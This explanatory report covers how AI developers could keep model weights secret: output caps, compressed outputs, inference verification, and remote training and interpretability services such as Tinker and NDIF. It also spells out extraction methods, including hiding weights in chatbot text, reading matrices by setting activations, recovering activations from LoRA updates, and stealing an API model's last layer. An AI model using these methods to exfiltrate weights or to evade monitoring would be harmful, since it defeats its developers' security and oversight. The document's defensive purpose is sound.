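Unlike a research server, a server that sells access to a model has to send out text all day, so its output limit can't be lower than what customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text per day, roughly the size of a leading model. A limit that allowed this much output would delay theft of the weights by about one day. A commenter on the post estimated 1 to 10 TB both for the weights and for each data centre's daily text output, and the post's author largely agreed.

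RAND's suggested SL4 limit looks very strict by comparison. At 1 TB per day, customers would use up a yearly allowance of 50 GB in 72 minutes. A company could spread the traffic over many separate sites, each with its own copy of the weights and its own allowance. But an attacker who reached several sites could take a different piece from each.

Compressing the text before it leaves would allow a lower limit. In Greenblatt's version, the developer puts copies of a weaker model inside and outside the protected area. The weaker model predicts each token, and the system gives shorter codes to more likely tokens. A token with a probability of one half takes about 1 bit, while one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes about 10. The computer outside makes the same predictions, so it can turn the codes back into text. A thief who reached only that computer could steal only the weaker model.

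In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) studied how far such compression could go. On real chatbot conversations, a general model reduced the text to 18 percent of its original size, and LoRAs trained for particular subjects reduced it to about 9 percent. By the post's estimate, this would lengthen the one-day delay to about ten days. Asking the model to rewrite its answers more briefly might double the delay again, though customers would no longer receive the original wording.

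The post also describes a much more extreme method, in which a small model drafts an answer and then improves it by asking a stronger model ten yes-or-no questions. Only the ten answers, one bit each, have to leave the protected area. This recovered 23 to 72 percent of the difference between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. The post estimates that the method could delay a theft by about 250 days if it worked every time, but it sometimes fails, and the post says it is not ready for use.

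An attacker would find it hard to use the whole connection, since customers would notice if their answers turned into random characters. The attacker would have to hide small amounts of data in text that still made sense. Brown and colleagues estimated how long this might take for a model with 1.8 trillion weights, assuming that the attacker controls 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the text they receive. Their assumptions imply about 16 years for the full weights, but only six months after 32-fold compression. If the developer has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing each day, compression raises the attacker's chance of finishing undetected from about 0.25 percent to 83 percent.

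Developers can look for this hidden data. A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. If a separate, trusted server has the prompt and the seed, it can repeat the calculation and check whether the model would have produced that text. Tiny differences between computers sometimes change a token, so the server has to estimate whether each mismatch could plausibly be accidental. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, tested such a check on several open models. For the largest, with 30 billion weights, the check left an attacker less than 0.5 percent of the text's capacity for hidden data, with false alarms in under 1 percent of cases. A theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days to complete undetected.

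The check detects theft but does not block it. An attacker willing to be caught could send everything at once, for example by taking a small piece from each of thousands of servers before anyone responds. The check and the output limit therefore work best together, because the limit slows an attacker who tries to take everything quickly, and the check can expose a theft spread over a longer period.

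This method would be much less useful for design B. The trusted server can compute what a chatbot should have answered, but nobody knows in advance what a researcher's own program should return. If the program hides weights in a chart, running it again will produce the same chart with the weights still in it. Rinberg and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their method can't protect against a model whose intended behaviour gives away its weights. For arbitrary research code, the cap has to provide most of the protection.

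### Would the limits harm legitimate work?

RAND did not settle its experts' disagreement on this question. Greenblatt is closer to those who expected the limits to work with little harm, but is far from certain. In 2024 Greenblatt gave about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the data centre in person, and about a 60 percent chance that limits and compressed output would be a useful defence, even without a strong guarantee. The post says that Greenblatt is not a security expert, and that the main uncertainty is how much text a model will produce relative to its size, which AI companies know better than outsiders do.

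The sceptics have a strong case when one limit has to cover both researchers and a large public service. The text sent to customers in a day can alone be as large as the weights, and better compression of the weights would make the same limit less protective. But a separate server for researchers doesn't have to carry this traffic. Research that ends in scores, charts or short pieces of text could fit within a strict total cap, and researchers would have to change little except to run their analysis on the server.

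An output limit would probably hinder researchers who explore activations without knowing what they are looking for, and anyone who needs to take large datasets or a fully fine-tuned model elsewhere. The dispute over such limits depends largely on how often this work comes up. A developer could find out by recording how much data its researchers already take out of the systems that hold the weights, then asking some of them to work under a quota for a few months. Neither RAND nor Anthropic has published results from such a trial.

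## Tinker: training a model through a few function calls

Tinker is a commercial training service that reverses the arrangement in RAND's design B. The researcher's code runs on their own computer, which doesn't need a GPU, and calls a handful of functions on the servers that hold the model. Thinking Machines, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, launched Tinker as a private beta in October 2025 and made it generally available that December, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025).

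Tinker's stated aim was to give researchers control over training without the work of running a GPU cluster. It offers only models whose weights are public, but a developer could use the same arrangement to withhold secret weights from its own researchers.

### What the researcher can call

Earlier training services, such as OpenAI's, accept a dataset and run an algorithm that the company wrote. Redwood Research considers this fine for anyone who wants exactly that algorithm and too inflexible for most research. Tinker splits training into smaller operations:

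1. Create a LoRA on top of a chosen model. The LoRA stays on the server.
2. Run `forward_backward`, which computes a forward pass and a backward pass on the researcher's examples and stores the gradients for the LoRA.
3. Run `optim_step`, which uses the stored gradients to update the LoRA.
4. Run `sample`, which generates text from the model with the LoRA attached.
5. Download the LoRA.

The researcher writes the program that controls what data to send, how to score the results and when to update the model. The researcher can implement most of the usual training methods by changing only that program.

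LoRA also keeps the service cheap because many customers can share one copy of the original weights W, with each customer's changes stored in a separate B and A. The server multiplies everyone's data by W in one batch, then adds the result of multiplying each customer's data by their own BA.

### One supervised step

In supervised training, the researcher supplies the correct answer and the model learns to make it more likely. For example, the question might be "What is the capital of France?" and the answer "Paris". The researcher's machine converts the text into tokens and gives each token a loss weight, 0 for the question and 1 for the answer, so that the model learns to produce only the answer. It then sends the tokens and loss weights to `forward_backward`.

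The server runs the forward pass and finds the probability the model gave to each correct token. If "Paris" had a probability of 0.5, its log-probability (the natural logarithm of the probability) is −0.69, and the loss is 0.69. The server then runs the backward pass and stores the gradients for B and A. According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker Documentation*, the researcher gets back the log-probabilities and the total loss. Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, a newer reference page, also mentions gradients among the results but doesn't detail them. A developer keeping its weights secret would have to keep any gradients on the server.

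The researcher then calls `optim_step` with a learning rate, which sets how far the LoRA's weights should move, and the server updates them. Throughout the step, the researcher's machine handles tokens, log-probabilities and a few settings, but no weights or activations.

This exchange also involves little data. At four bytes per log-probability, a step on a million tokens returns about 4 MB, roughly the size of one token's activations in the 126-layer model described earlier.

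### One reinforcement-learning step

Reinforcement learning takes an extra exchange, because the model has to produce answers before anyone can score them. The table follows one mathematics problem.

| Stage | Researcher's machine | Server |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Sends the problem and asks for four answers | Runs the model and returns four answers, with a log-probability for each token |
| Score | Marks one answer right and three wrong, giving rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 | Does nothing |
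| Compare | Subtracts the average reward of 0.25, leaving 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25 | Does nothing |
| Compute gradients | Sends back the answers, their log-probabilities and the adjusted rewards | Runs both passes, stores the gradients and returns new log-probabilities |
| Update | Sends a learning rate | Changes the LoRA |

The update makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely. The server needs the old log-probabilities because the model may have changed since it generated the answers. If a token's probability was 0.2 then and is 0.3 now, the server multiplies that token's adjusted reward by 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5. This corrects the bias caused by training one version of the model on another version's answers.

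The researcher keeps the grading program, which could be a simple answer checker, a set of software tests or another AI model. The server needs only the resulting numbers.

### Whether a custom loss could leak the weights

RAND warned that an engineer could easily extract a model's weights with code that runs the model with an arbitrary loss function and returns the loss, which appears to rule out a service like Tinker. RAND did not explain how the extraction would work, and the danger depends on what the loss function can access.

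In an ordinary research script, the loss function runs in the same program as the model and can read any number in it. A dishonest researcher could define the "loss" as the value of one weight and read out each weight in turn, as with the function that reads weights by position.

A custom loss in Tinker can use only the model's log-probabilities and the researcher's own data. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* describes the original version, in which the loss function stays on the researcher's machine. One of the page's examples is a multiple-choice question in which the loss should depend only on the tokens for the four answer letters.

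Suppose the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, and B is correct. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The server runs a forward pass and returns the four log-probabilities.
2. The researcher's machine works out B's share of the total, 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25, and the loss, −ln 0.25 = 1.39.
3. It calculates how the loss would change with each log-probability. The results are 0.5 for A, −0.75 for B, and 0.125 each for C and D.
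4. It sends those four numbers to the server, which multiplies each by the matching log-probability, adds them up and runs a backward pass on the sum.

The sum is a different formula from the researcher's loss, but it has the same gradients for the LoRA. The server can compute how the model's outputs depend on the weights, so by the chain rule, the only other information it needs is how the loss depends on those outputs.

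The researcher's own machine calculates the loss from the log-probabilities, so the researcher learns nothing from the loss that the log-probabilities didn't already reveal. RAND's warning applies to a loss whose code can access the parameters, and much less to one calculated only from outputs. The outputs still carry some risk, because log-probabilities can leak part of a model's last layer. The restriction to outputs also prevents researchers from using Tinker's custom losses to train a model on a score of its activations.

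Running the loss on the researcher's machine is also slow. With the extra forward pass, a step requires 1.5 times the computation of a normal step and can take up to three times as long. By late 2026, Thinking Machines was testing a faster version that can upload the loss function and run it on the server. This puts a researcher's code next to the weights, so the restrictions on that code become important.

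Thinking Machines' *ServiceClient* lists the rules for the function. The function receives the log-probabilities and the researcher's own inputs, and can use only mathematical operations from two standard libraries. It cannot bring in outside numbers or include parts of a neural network. The software converts the function into a fixed list of calculations before uploading it, and rejects any function that breaks the rules.

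These rules would stop a loss from reading a weight directly. However, according to the page, the check is part of the software on the researcher's machine, so a dishonest researcher could alter it. A developer protecting secret weights would need to repeat the check on the server.

### What a downloaded LoRA gives away

A downloaded LoRA leaves W on the server but reveals some of the architecture. The file contains a B and an A for each matrix that the researcher trained, so it shows how many such matrices there are and their dimensions. Redwood Research lists hiding the architecture as a benefit of a Tinker-like interface, although it suspects that architectural changes account for only a minority of progress since the transformer. A developer who wanted to hide the architecture could not let researchers download ordinary LoRA files.

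Training also poses a less obvious risk to the weights themselves, because it computes B and A from the model's activations and gradients. In the two-weight network, for example, an input of 3 produced an activation of 6, and the gradient for the network's output was −4.

Suppose a researcher adds a LoRA to the second weight, which becomes 0.5 + ba, with b = 0 and a = 1 at the start. The gradient for b is −4 × 1 × 6 = −24. With the simplest training rule and a learning rate of 0.01, b rises to 0.24. After downloading b, the researcher knows every number in this calculation except the activation, and can recover it by calculating 0.24 ÷ (0.01 × 4 × 1) = 6. Dividing 6 by the input gives the first weight, 2.

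Real training is harder to reverse. Tinker's default training rule, Adam, adjusts for the size of each gradient, so the first step would raise b by about 0.01 whether the gradient was −24 or −2, revealing only the gradient's sign. An attacker might learn more by training on two examples at once and changing how much each counts to find the point where b reverses direction. In a large model, a rank-32 LoRA also mixes thousands of activations into 32 numbers for each matrix, and an attacker would have to separate the contributions of many layers.

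Given this evidence, a developer should test whether someone could recover a large model's weights from its LoRAs before treating the files as harmless, especially if researchers can make thousands of them. The evidence doesn't prove that such recovery is possible, and Tinker's customers have little reason to try it because they can download the base models.

The simplest protection is to remove the download function. Researchers can already save a LoRA on Tinker's server and sample from it there. They could still learn something by comparing the model's log-probabilities before and after a training step, but much less than from the whole LoRA file. An output limit would also make downloads difficult. If the LoRA for a 1 TB model were 0.8 percent of the model's size, as in the earlier example of a single matrix, it would be 8 GB, which would use up eight months of one researcher's quota in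 RAND's example.

### Would AI companies' own researchers use it?

In the Redwood Research essay, Buck Shlegeris argues that most machine learning research at leading AI companies could continue without direct access to the weights of dangerous models. Researchers could do much of it through an interface like Tinker, including work on reinforcement-learning algorithms, new training tasks and how training affects a model's personality. They could do most of the rest on small models or early, less capable versions of large ones. The main exception is the study of model internals.

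Shlegeris also expects researchers to accept the change. They already like running models on a central server because it saves them from setting up their own. Earlier training services were too limited to be as popular, but Shlegeris thinks Tinker is flexible enough that people would choose it even if they had direct access to the weights.

The essay discloses that Thinking Machines gave Redwood Research early access. In return, Redwood reported bugs and let the company use its name in the launch announcement. The announcement lists Redwood beside groups at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley, and mentions that Redwood used Tinker to train a model with 32 billion weights on AI control tasks, which concern keeping AI systems safe even if they try to cause harm. The Berkeley group used Tinker for its own training method, in which several agents use tools over many turns. These uses support the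 claim about flexibility, though the groups worked with open models and did not have the faster internal tools of a large AI company.

Shlegeris is less sure about efficiency. Each training step needs a couple of exchanges over the network, and a general interface leaves less room to tune the calculation for a particular project. If AI systems take over more research, companies may work harder to save computing power, and a small inefficiency would then matter more. But serving many researchers at once saves computing power, and Shlegeris does not know which effect would be larger.

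Tinker reduces network delay by letting a program submit `forward_backward` and `optim_step` together, without waiting for the first result. The server then runs them in order. A custom loss computed on the researcher's machine still incurs the delay, because the server needs that machine's result before it can finish. Thinking Machines calculates that a LoRA training pass takes slightly more than two-thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning, because the server doesn't have to compute gradients for W. These savings don't establish whether Tinker is efficient enough for a company that would otherwise write highly optimized training code for its own hardware.

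Someone could still attack the servers behind the interface, but Shlegeris thinks these would be far easier to defend than weights that many people can open. A researcher could also use the permitted functions to train harmful behaviour into a model while hiding it from the company's monitoring. Shlegeris says it is unclear whether anyone can prevent or detect this.

### Where a LoRA falls short

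Tinker trains only LoRAs, so its value for research depends on how often a LoRA can stand in for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines has evidence that it often can, from experiments that covered ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each case. The best rate for a LoRA is about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning, so a researcher who reuses the full fine-tuning rate may wrongly conclude that LoRA doesn't work.

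The experiments also showed that, to succeed, LoRA has to cover all the layers, not only the attention layers that the original LoRA paper recommended. In some cases LoRA did worse when each step used a large batch of examples, and raising the rank did not help.

Later work on reinforcement learning mostly agrees. *SRPO* (2026), a paper on a method for training models to reason, reports that a rank-128 LoRA reached 97.8 percent of full fine-tuning's score on a mathematics competition. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) found that LoRA suits reinforcement learning on mathematics better than full fine-tuning does, if the researcher scales the LoRA's effect properly.

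The results are worse when a model has to learn a long procedure from examples. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) trained models to handle travel bookings, technical support and insurance claims. Each task had a flowchart that the model had to learn from sample conversations. An AI judge scored from 1 to 5 how well the model followed the procedure.

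| Task | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking (3-billion-weight model) | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Technical support (8-billion-weight model) | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Insurance claims (8-billion-weight model) | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |

The LoRA models usually finished travel conversations, but they skipped decisions or left out necessary information. A second AI judge found smaller gaps in the same direction.

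Part of the gap may come from the training settings. Thinking Machines divides a LoRA's effect by its rank so that one learning rate suits every rank. Dennis and colleagues used a scaling that cancels this division, so at rank 128 their early training steps were about eight times as large as Thinking Machines' recipe would give at the same learning rate. They tried only one learning rate for LoRA, and the travel scores fell at higher ranks, as one would expect if the steps were too large.

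But the two recipes use the same scaling at rank 16, where LoRA still scored only 2.50 on travel booking. The dataset also doesn't seem too large for a rank-16 LoRA. As a rough rule, Thinking Machines recommends at least as many trainable numbers as tokens the model learns from. The rank-16 LoRA had 13 million trainable numbers for 1,912 conversations, so it should have been large enough unless the conversations averaged more than 6,800 such tokens each, which is unlikely for exchanges of 4 to 17 turns.

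The study also casts doubt on how Thinking Machines measured success in its supervised experiments. They compared loss, which measures how well a model predicts the tokens in a text, but equal losses don't guarantee equal behaviour. In the travel task, the rank-32 LoRA had a lower loss than full fine-tuning on new conversations (0.81 against 0.89) but followed the procedure much less well.

Dennis and colleagues attribute the gap to the structure of the weight changes that full fine-tuning made. By their measure, even the best rank-128 approximation would capture at most about half of those changes. This gives their explanation some support, but it doesn't rule out a good low-rank solution, because different weight changes can produce the same behaviour.

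*TimeWarp* (2026) found a similar problem in agents that use websites. LoRA did significantly worse than full fine-tuning at every rank tested, and agents trained with it tended to stop too early with a wrong result. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites work by Biderman and colleagues on LoRA's weakness with large datasets. In that work, a rank-256 LoRA matched full fine-tuning at following instructions but not at continued training on large amounts of text.

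A LoRA experiment might also miss side effects of a company's own training if the company uses full fine-tuning for its products. In one reinforcement-learning comparison, *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that LoRA moved the weights only about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did.

Shlegeris notes that the same functions could train all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, and Together AI's *API Reference* describes a server that offers both options. Full fine-tuning needs more hardware because the server must hold a separate copy of the model for each researcher. Thinking Machines estimates that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model. The interface also couldn't let researchers download a fully fine-tuned model, since it would be a complete and only slightly altered copy of the secret one.

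### Tinker and similar services in late 2026

Tinker now covers much larger models than it did at launch. Thinking Machines' *What's new* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model and the largest on the service, and Inkling 2 Small, Thinking Machines' own model with 594 billion weights. Researchers can also train some models on images and choose a new training rule called Dimuon. The company is testing a method to keep reinforcement learning stable when the model that writes the answers differs from the one being trained. In 2025 it planned to add full fine-tuning, but its current overview, *Tinker*, still describes only LoRA.

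The models are still open. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) points out that the company might keep some of its later models closed. Offering one of those on Tinker would test whether the interface can protect weights that customers can't get elsewhere.

Other companies have copied the design closely enough that some programs written for Tinker can run on their servers. Fireworks AI uses Tinker's software library and divides the work for custom losses the same way, while Baseten offers a compatible version. *JoyNexus* (2026), which applies the idea to models that control robots, describes a group of "Tinker-style" research systems. TuFT is an open-source server that works with Tinker's library. An organization can run it on its own machines, so it would not have to send its model to an outside provider or build everything from scratch.

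There is still no clear public evidence that a leading AI developer makes its own researchers train secret models this way. Shlegeris wrote that many people at AI companies had already known a design this good was possible, which suggests that some companies had considered or built something similar but doesn't show that any had removed direct access to the weights.

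## NDIF and NNsight: studying a model's internals remotely

Tinker returns only a model's outputs, so researchers can't use it to study activations. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service, lets them read and change the internals of large models that run on shared servers. A team based at Northeastern University develops NDIF with funding from the National Science Foundation. The team also created NNsight, the software library researchers use to write their experiments.

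Unlike Tinker, NDIF runs the researcher's experiment on the server that holds the model, as in RAND's design B. The activations, which are far larger than the instructions for analysing them, can stay there.

### How an experiment reaches the model

NNsight extends PyTorch, a Python library that AI researchers commonly use to write neural networks. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion weights, continues the phrase "The truth is the". When the researcher uses three lines of code to set three activations in one layer to 10, the model inverts its answer, for instance by producing "lie" instead of "truth".

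These lines look like ordinary PyTorch, but NNsight records them as an "intervention graph" instead of running them on the researcher's computer. The graph describes the operations and the points where they connect to the model. At each point, the graph either takes a value out of the model's calculation or puts a new one in. An experiment can't use a value from a late layer to change an earlier layer in the same pass, because the late layer's value hasn't been computed when the earlier layer runs.

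In the version that the paper describes, a remote experiment has five steps:

1. NNsight downloads a skeleton of the model, which contains the names and dimensions of its parts but no weights.
2. The researcher writes the experiment. NNsight can use the skeleton to check that the dimensions fit before it sends anything.
3. NNsight sends the prompts and the graph to NDIF.
4. NDIF connects the operations to a model that it has already loaded, and runs the two together.
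5. NDIF returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

The shared model does not change, so the next user gets the original. A researcher can also group many runs into one request, so values can pass from one run to the next without leaving the server. The paper includes sample code that uses this to train a LoRA on a model with 70 billion weights.

### Replacing one activation with another

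Activation patching tests whether particular activations cause part of a model's answer. The researcher records those activations while the model processes one prompt, swaps them in while it processes another, and measures how the output changes.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use the prompts "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". The model normally completes the second with "Paris". Their code replaces the 4,096 activations that an early layer produces for the last token of "Louvre" with those for the last token of "Colosseum". The model then completes the Louvre prompt with "Rome".

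To measure the effect, a researcher can subtract the logit for "Paris" from the logit for "Rome", with and without the substitution.

| Step | What the server does | What crosses the network |
|---|---|---|
| Send | Receives the experiment | The two prompts and the description of the operations |
| Baseline | Processes the Louvre prompt and calculates the difference | Nothing |
| Record | Processes the Colosseum prompt and keeps the chosen activations | Nothing |
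| Substitute | Processes the Louvre prompt with the Colosseum activations in place, and calculates the difference again | Nothing |
| Return | Sends the results | Two numbers |

Suppose the difference is −4 before the substitution and 3 after it, a change of 7. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so "Paris" is about 55 times (e⁴) as likely as "Rome" at first, and "Rome" is about 20 times (e³) as likely as "Paris" after the substitution.

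The paper's code for this example downloads more data because it returns the logits for every token of both prompts. Llama 3.1 has 128,256 possible tokens, so at two bytes per logit and about 12 tokens per prompt, the download is roughly 6 MB. The researcher learns only one word from it. An output limit would force researchers to make the comparison on the server, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues did in some of their speed tests.

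Activation patching gives stronger evidence than the classifier described earlier because it shows that later layers use the information, not just that the model carries it. However, one substitution doesn't explain the whole mechanism. Trying all 32 layers of this model at 12 token positions would take 384 substitutions, but the results would be only 384 numbers.

### How much time the service saves

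Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 prompts, on a dedicated server and through NDIF. The table gives some of their times, in seconds.

| Model | Loading, own server | Loading, NDIF | Experiment, own server | Experiment, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million weights | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| OPT, 66 billion weights | 23.7 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 43.6 | 0.70 | 1.99 | 2.37 |

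The paper states that remote execution is faster for models with at least 3 billion weights. This is true only if loading time is included, because the experiment itself ran slower through NDIF for every model compared. For the Llama model, NDIF saved about 43 seconds of loading but added about 0.4 seconds per experiment. A researcher who kept the model loaded on their own server would make up the extra loading time after about 114 experiments. But they would need a server large enough for the model, and NDIF is meant to spare researchers that expense.

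The paper also compares NDIF with Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers each run some of a model's layers. To change an activation in Petals, a researcher has to download it, edit it on their own computer and send it back. The two systems were about equally fast at ordinary text processing. NDIF was much faster at activation patching because the activations stayed on the server, so NDIF also sent out less data.

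In a test with up to 100 simulated users sharing a model, the typical waiting time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, because the server handled one request at a time.

### The gap between studied models and leading models

NDIF's developers wanted to help academics study larger models. They examined 184 papers on the internals of open models and recorded the largest model in each. In 2019 and 2020, the median newly released open model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers. By 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

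The studied models were also much less capable. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 percent used models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25 percent. More capable open models were available by then, and closed models were even more capable.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues attribute part of the gap to hardware and engineering. A model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte of GPU memory, so researchers must split it across several machines and adapt their experiments to the split. This is plausible, but researchers may also choose small models because they are easier to understand. The papers all came from one literature survey's reference list, so they may not represent the whole field, and the figures end in 2024.

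### A European pilot

In *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) tested whether a European university could run its own version of NDIF. They set it up on an eight-GPU server at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. A 70-billion-weight model used five GPUs, an 8-billion-weight model used two, and GPT-2, a small model from 2019, used the last one.

The pilot ran from May 12 to June 25, 2025. The team received 29 applications and chose 16 researchers from seven countries, partly based on whether their experiments would work on the system. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about research that doesn't suit a remote service.

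Use grew to more than 700 requests on one day in late June. Activation patching and the "logit lens" were among the most common methods. The logit lens passes a middle layer's activations through the model's final layer to see which token they would produce. On average, participants rated the system 4.2 out of 5 for getting started and ease of use, and 4.0 for how intuitive it was. About half estimated that it saved them 10 to 30 percent of their time, a third estimated 30 to 50 percent, and one person estimated more.

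Heithoff and colleagues caution that few participants gave feedback. The shares would be consistent with six respondents, with three in the first category, two in the second and one in the third. If only six people responded, their ratings show that some researchers liked working this way, but not how common that view was.

Participants mainly complained about crashes, interrupted experiments and slow downloads, with some downloads of activations taking up to 30 minutes. They asked for compressed results and for a way to run several steps in one operation, such as picking the strongest activations and then training a probe (a small classifier) on them. Both changes would also reduce how much data leaves the server.

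Participants mostly used GPT-2 and the 8-billion-weight model, and only occasionally the 70-billion-weight one. This suggests that better access alone may not close the gap that NDIF's developers found, at least within six weeks.

### What a secret model would require

NDIF and eDIF show that researchers can do a range of interpretability work without holding the weights. They provide much weaker evidence that such a service can keep the weights secret, because NDIF is meant to share computing and hosts models whose weights are already public. It checks a user's permission through Hugging Face, the website where users can download the models.

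Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it technically feasible for developers of closed models to run a similar service, and encourage them to do so. But in 2025 Heithoff and colleagues still described research on the internals of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as practically infeasible for outsiders. Anthropic's own researchers have had remote access to internals since at least 2021 through a private system called Garçon. Garçon shows that a closed developer can find remote access useful, but it accepts arbitrary code, so it does not by itself prevent copying.

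#### Removing parameter reads

The simplest change is to stop researchers from reading the weights through the service. The project page for Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues' *NNsight and NDIF* lists access to parameters as a feature. According to the paper, users work with a copy of the parameters and cannot directly access the originals. This protects the shared model from accidental changes but does not keep the weights secret, because the copy contains the same numbers.

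Removing this feature would not be enough, because a researcher who can set activations can use them to read the weights. In the two-weight network from earlier, setting the activation between the weights to 1 gives an output of 0.5, which is the second weight.

The same method works on a matrix. If the input is 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, the output is one column of the matrix. Reading all 67 million weights of an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix takes 8,192 such inputs. A long prompt makes this faster, since each token position can carry a different input.

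Current versions of NNsight have the necessary functions. The library's official download page, *nnsight* on PyPI, shows how to apply part of a model out of order. Its example is the logit lens, a standard research method, but the same function would accept the inputs that reveal a matrix.

#### Restricting operations

A developer could allow researchers to substitute only activations that the model computed itself. The Colosseum experiment would still work, but the "truth" experiment would not, because it sets activations to a number the researcher chose.

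Even under this rule, a researcher who can read the activations on both sides of a matrix could solve for its weights. For the matrix above, 8,192 sufficiently different tokens would be enough, apart from rounding errors. A secure interface would therefore have to restrict which activations it returns, or return only results such as a classifier's accuracy.

Checking the submitted code has also become harder. In the original design, the server received a graph of known operations, which a program could check against a list of permitted ones. Newer versions send Python functions instead. Fiotto-Kaufman (2026) changed the format from compiled code to source code so that the researcher and the server could use different versions of Python. Researchers can now also send their own supporting modules with an experiment.

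The January 2026 edition of NDIF's manual includes a "Python Module Whitelist" in its chapter on remote execution. Such a whitelist can help keep submitted code away from the server's files and network, if the server enforces it strictly. It can't protect secret weights on its own, because code can read a matrix one column at a time using only ordinary arithmetic. Source code is at least easier to review than compiled code, and a developer could keep a record of every experiment.

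#### Limiting output and isolating users

An output limit would block much of what the other restrictions allow. At two bytes per weight, the matrix in the example is 134 MB. A researcher with the monthly share of 17 MB calculated earlier would need about eight months to extract it, and a large model has hundreds of matrices.

NDIF's director, David Bau, made an early proposal for such a limit in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024). He suggests that services hosting closed models combine a contractual ban on extracting weights with a cap on outgoing data. The cap would be low enough that stealing the weights would take the combined bandwidth of all users for many months or years, giving the provider time to notice.

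Bau expects researchers to be able to do the full range of legitimate work with very small downloads. The European pilot had no quota, and its 30-minute downloads show that researchers don't necessarily keep downloads small without one. But the features participants asked for suggest that many downloads were avoidable.

The cap would also have to count values sent out before the final result, since NNsight can now pause a remote experiment and run part of it on the researcher's computer. NNsight's PyPI page also explains how to use the library with AI agents, which could submit small requests all day.

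Finally, the developer would have to isolate users from one another. NDIF does this by keeping each experiment's changes temporary, which works as long as the submitted operations can't reach outside the experiment. Garçon gives each user a separate copy of the model, because researchers can run any code and could otherwise interfere with each other's work. This allows more freedom but requires far more GPU memory. Ten researchers working at the same time on a 1 TB model would need enough for ten copies.

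### What the interface reveals about the architecture

An interpretability interface also has to let researchers name the part of the model they want to study, and these names reveal how the model is built. In the "truth" experiment, the code refers to input number 8929 of `model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj`. Since numbering starts at zero, this shows that the model has at least 17 layers and that this part of each layer probably has at least 8,930 inputs. The skeleton that NNsight downloads gives the names and dimensions of the model's other parts. Newer versions of NNsight can also trace individual operations inside a part's code.

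Some of this may be valuable to a closed developer. A new architecture would count as one of the algorithmic insights in RAND's later study. That study cites an estimate that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A competitor who learned of an improvement could save the time and money needed to find it.

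RAND considers these insights much harder to contain than weights. A developer can keep weights on a few servers, but an insight may exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and it may be too small for an output limit to stop.

RAND's main recommendation is therefore compartmentalization, dividing up information so that few people know all of it. This conflicts with interpretability research, because someone trying to explain a model's behaviour may need to follow a calculation through every part of the model.

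A developer could hide some details by giving the model's parts neutral labels, such as "block 16, output", and returning summaries instead of full activations. This would be enough for many classifiers and some substitutions, but not for a researcher who wants to know what a particular component does, especially if that component is what the developer wants to hide.

The developer could also accept the disclosure. RAND notes that an organization may reasonably protect its weights more strongly than its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. Redwood Research suspects that architecture accounts for only a minority of recent progress, which would also favor accepting the disclosure. The developer can accept it more easily when the users are its own interpretability staff, who may already know the architecture, than when they are outside researchers, who would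 learn it through the interface.

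## What a public model interface leaked in 2024

NDIF returns a model's internal numbers, while a commercial service returns little more than text. Until 2024, most specialists thought it impractical to recover a large model's weights from such limited output. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one complete layer from each of two OpenAI models through the ordinary paid interface, for less than $20 in total.

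### What the researchers recovered

They recovered the last layer, which turns the model's final activations into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. This layer is a matrix with one row per token, and the length of each row is the model's hidden size, the number of final activations. The hidden size gives a rough idea of how large the whole model is, and OpenAI had not confirmed it for these models.

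The team came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. With OpenAI's permission, it tried five models that were available on January 1, 2024.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the hidden size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
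| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

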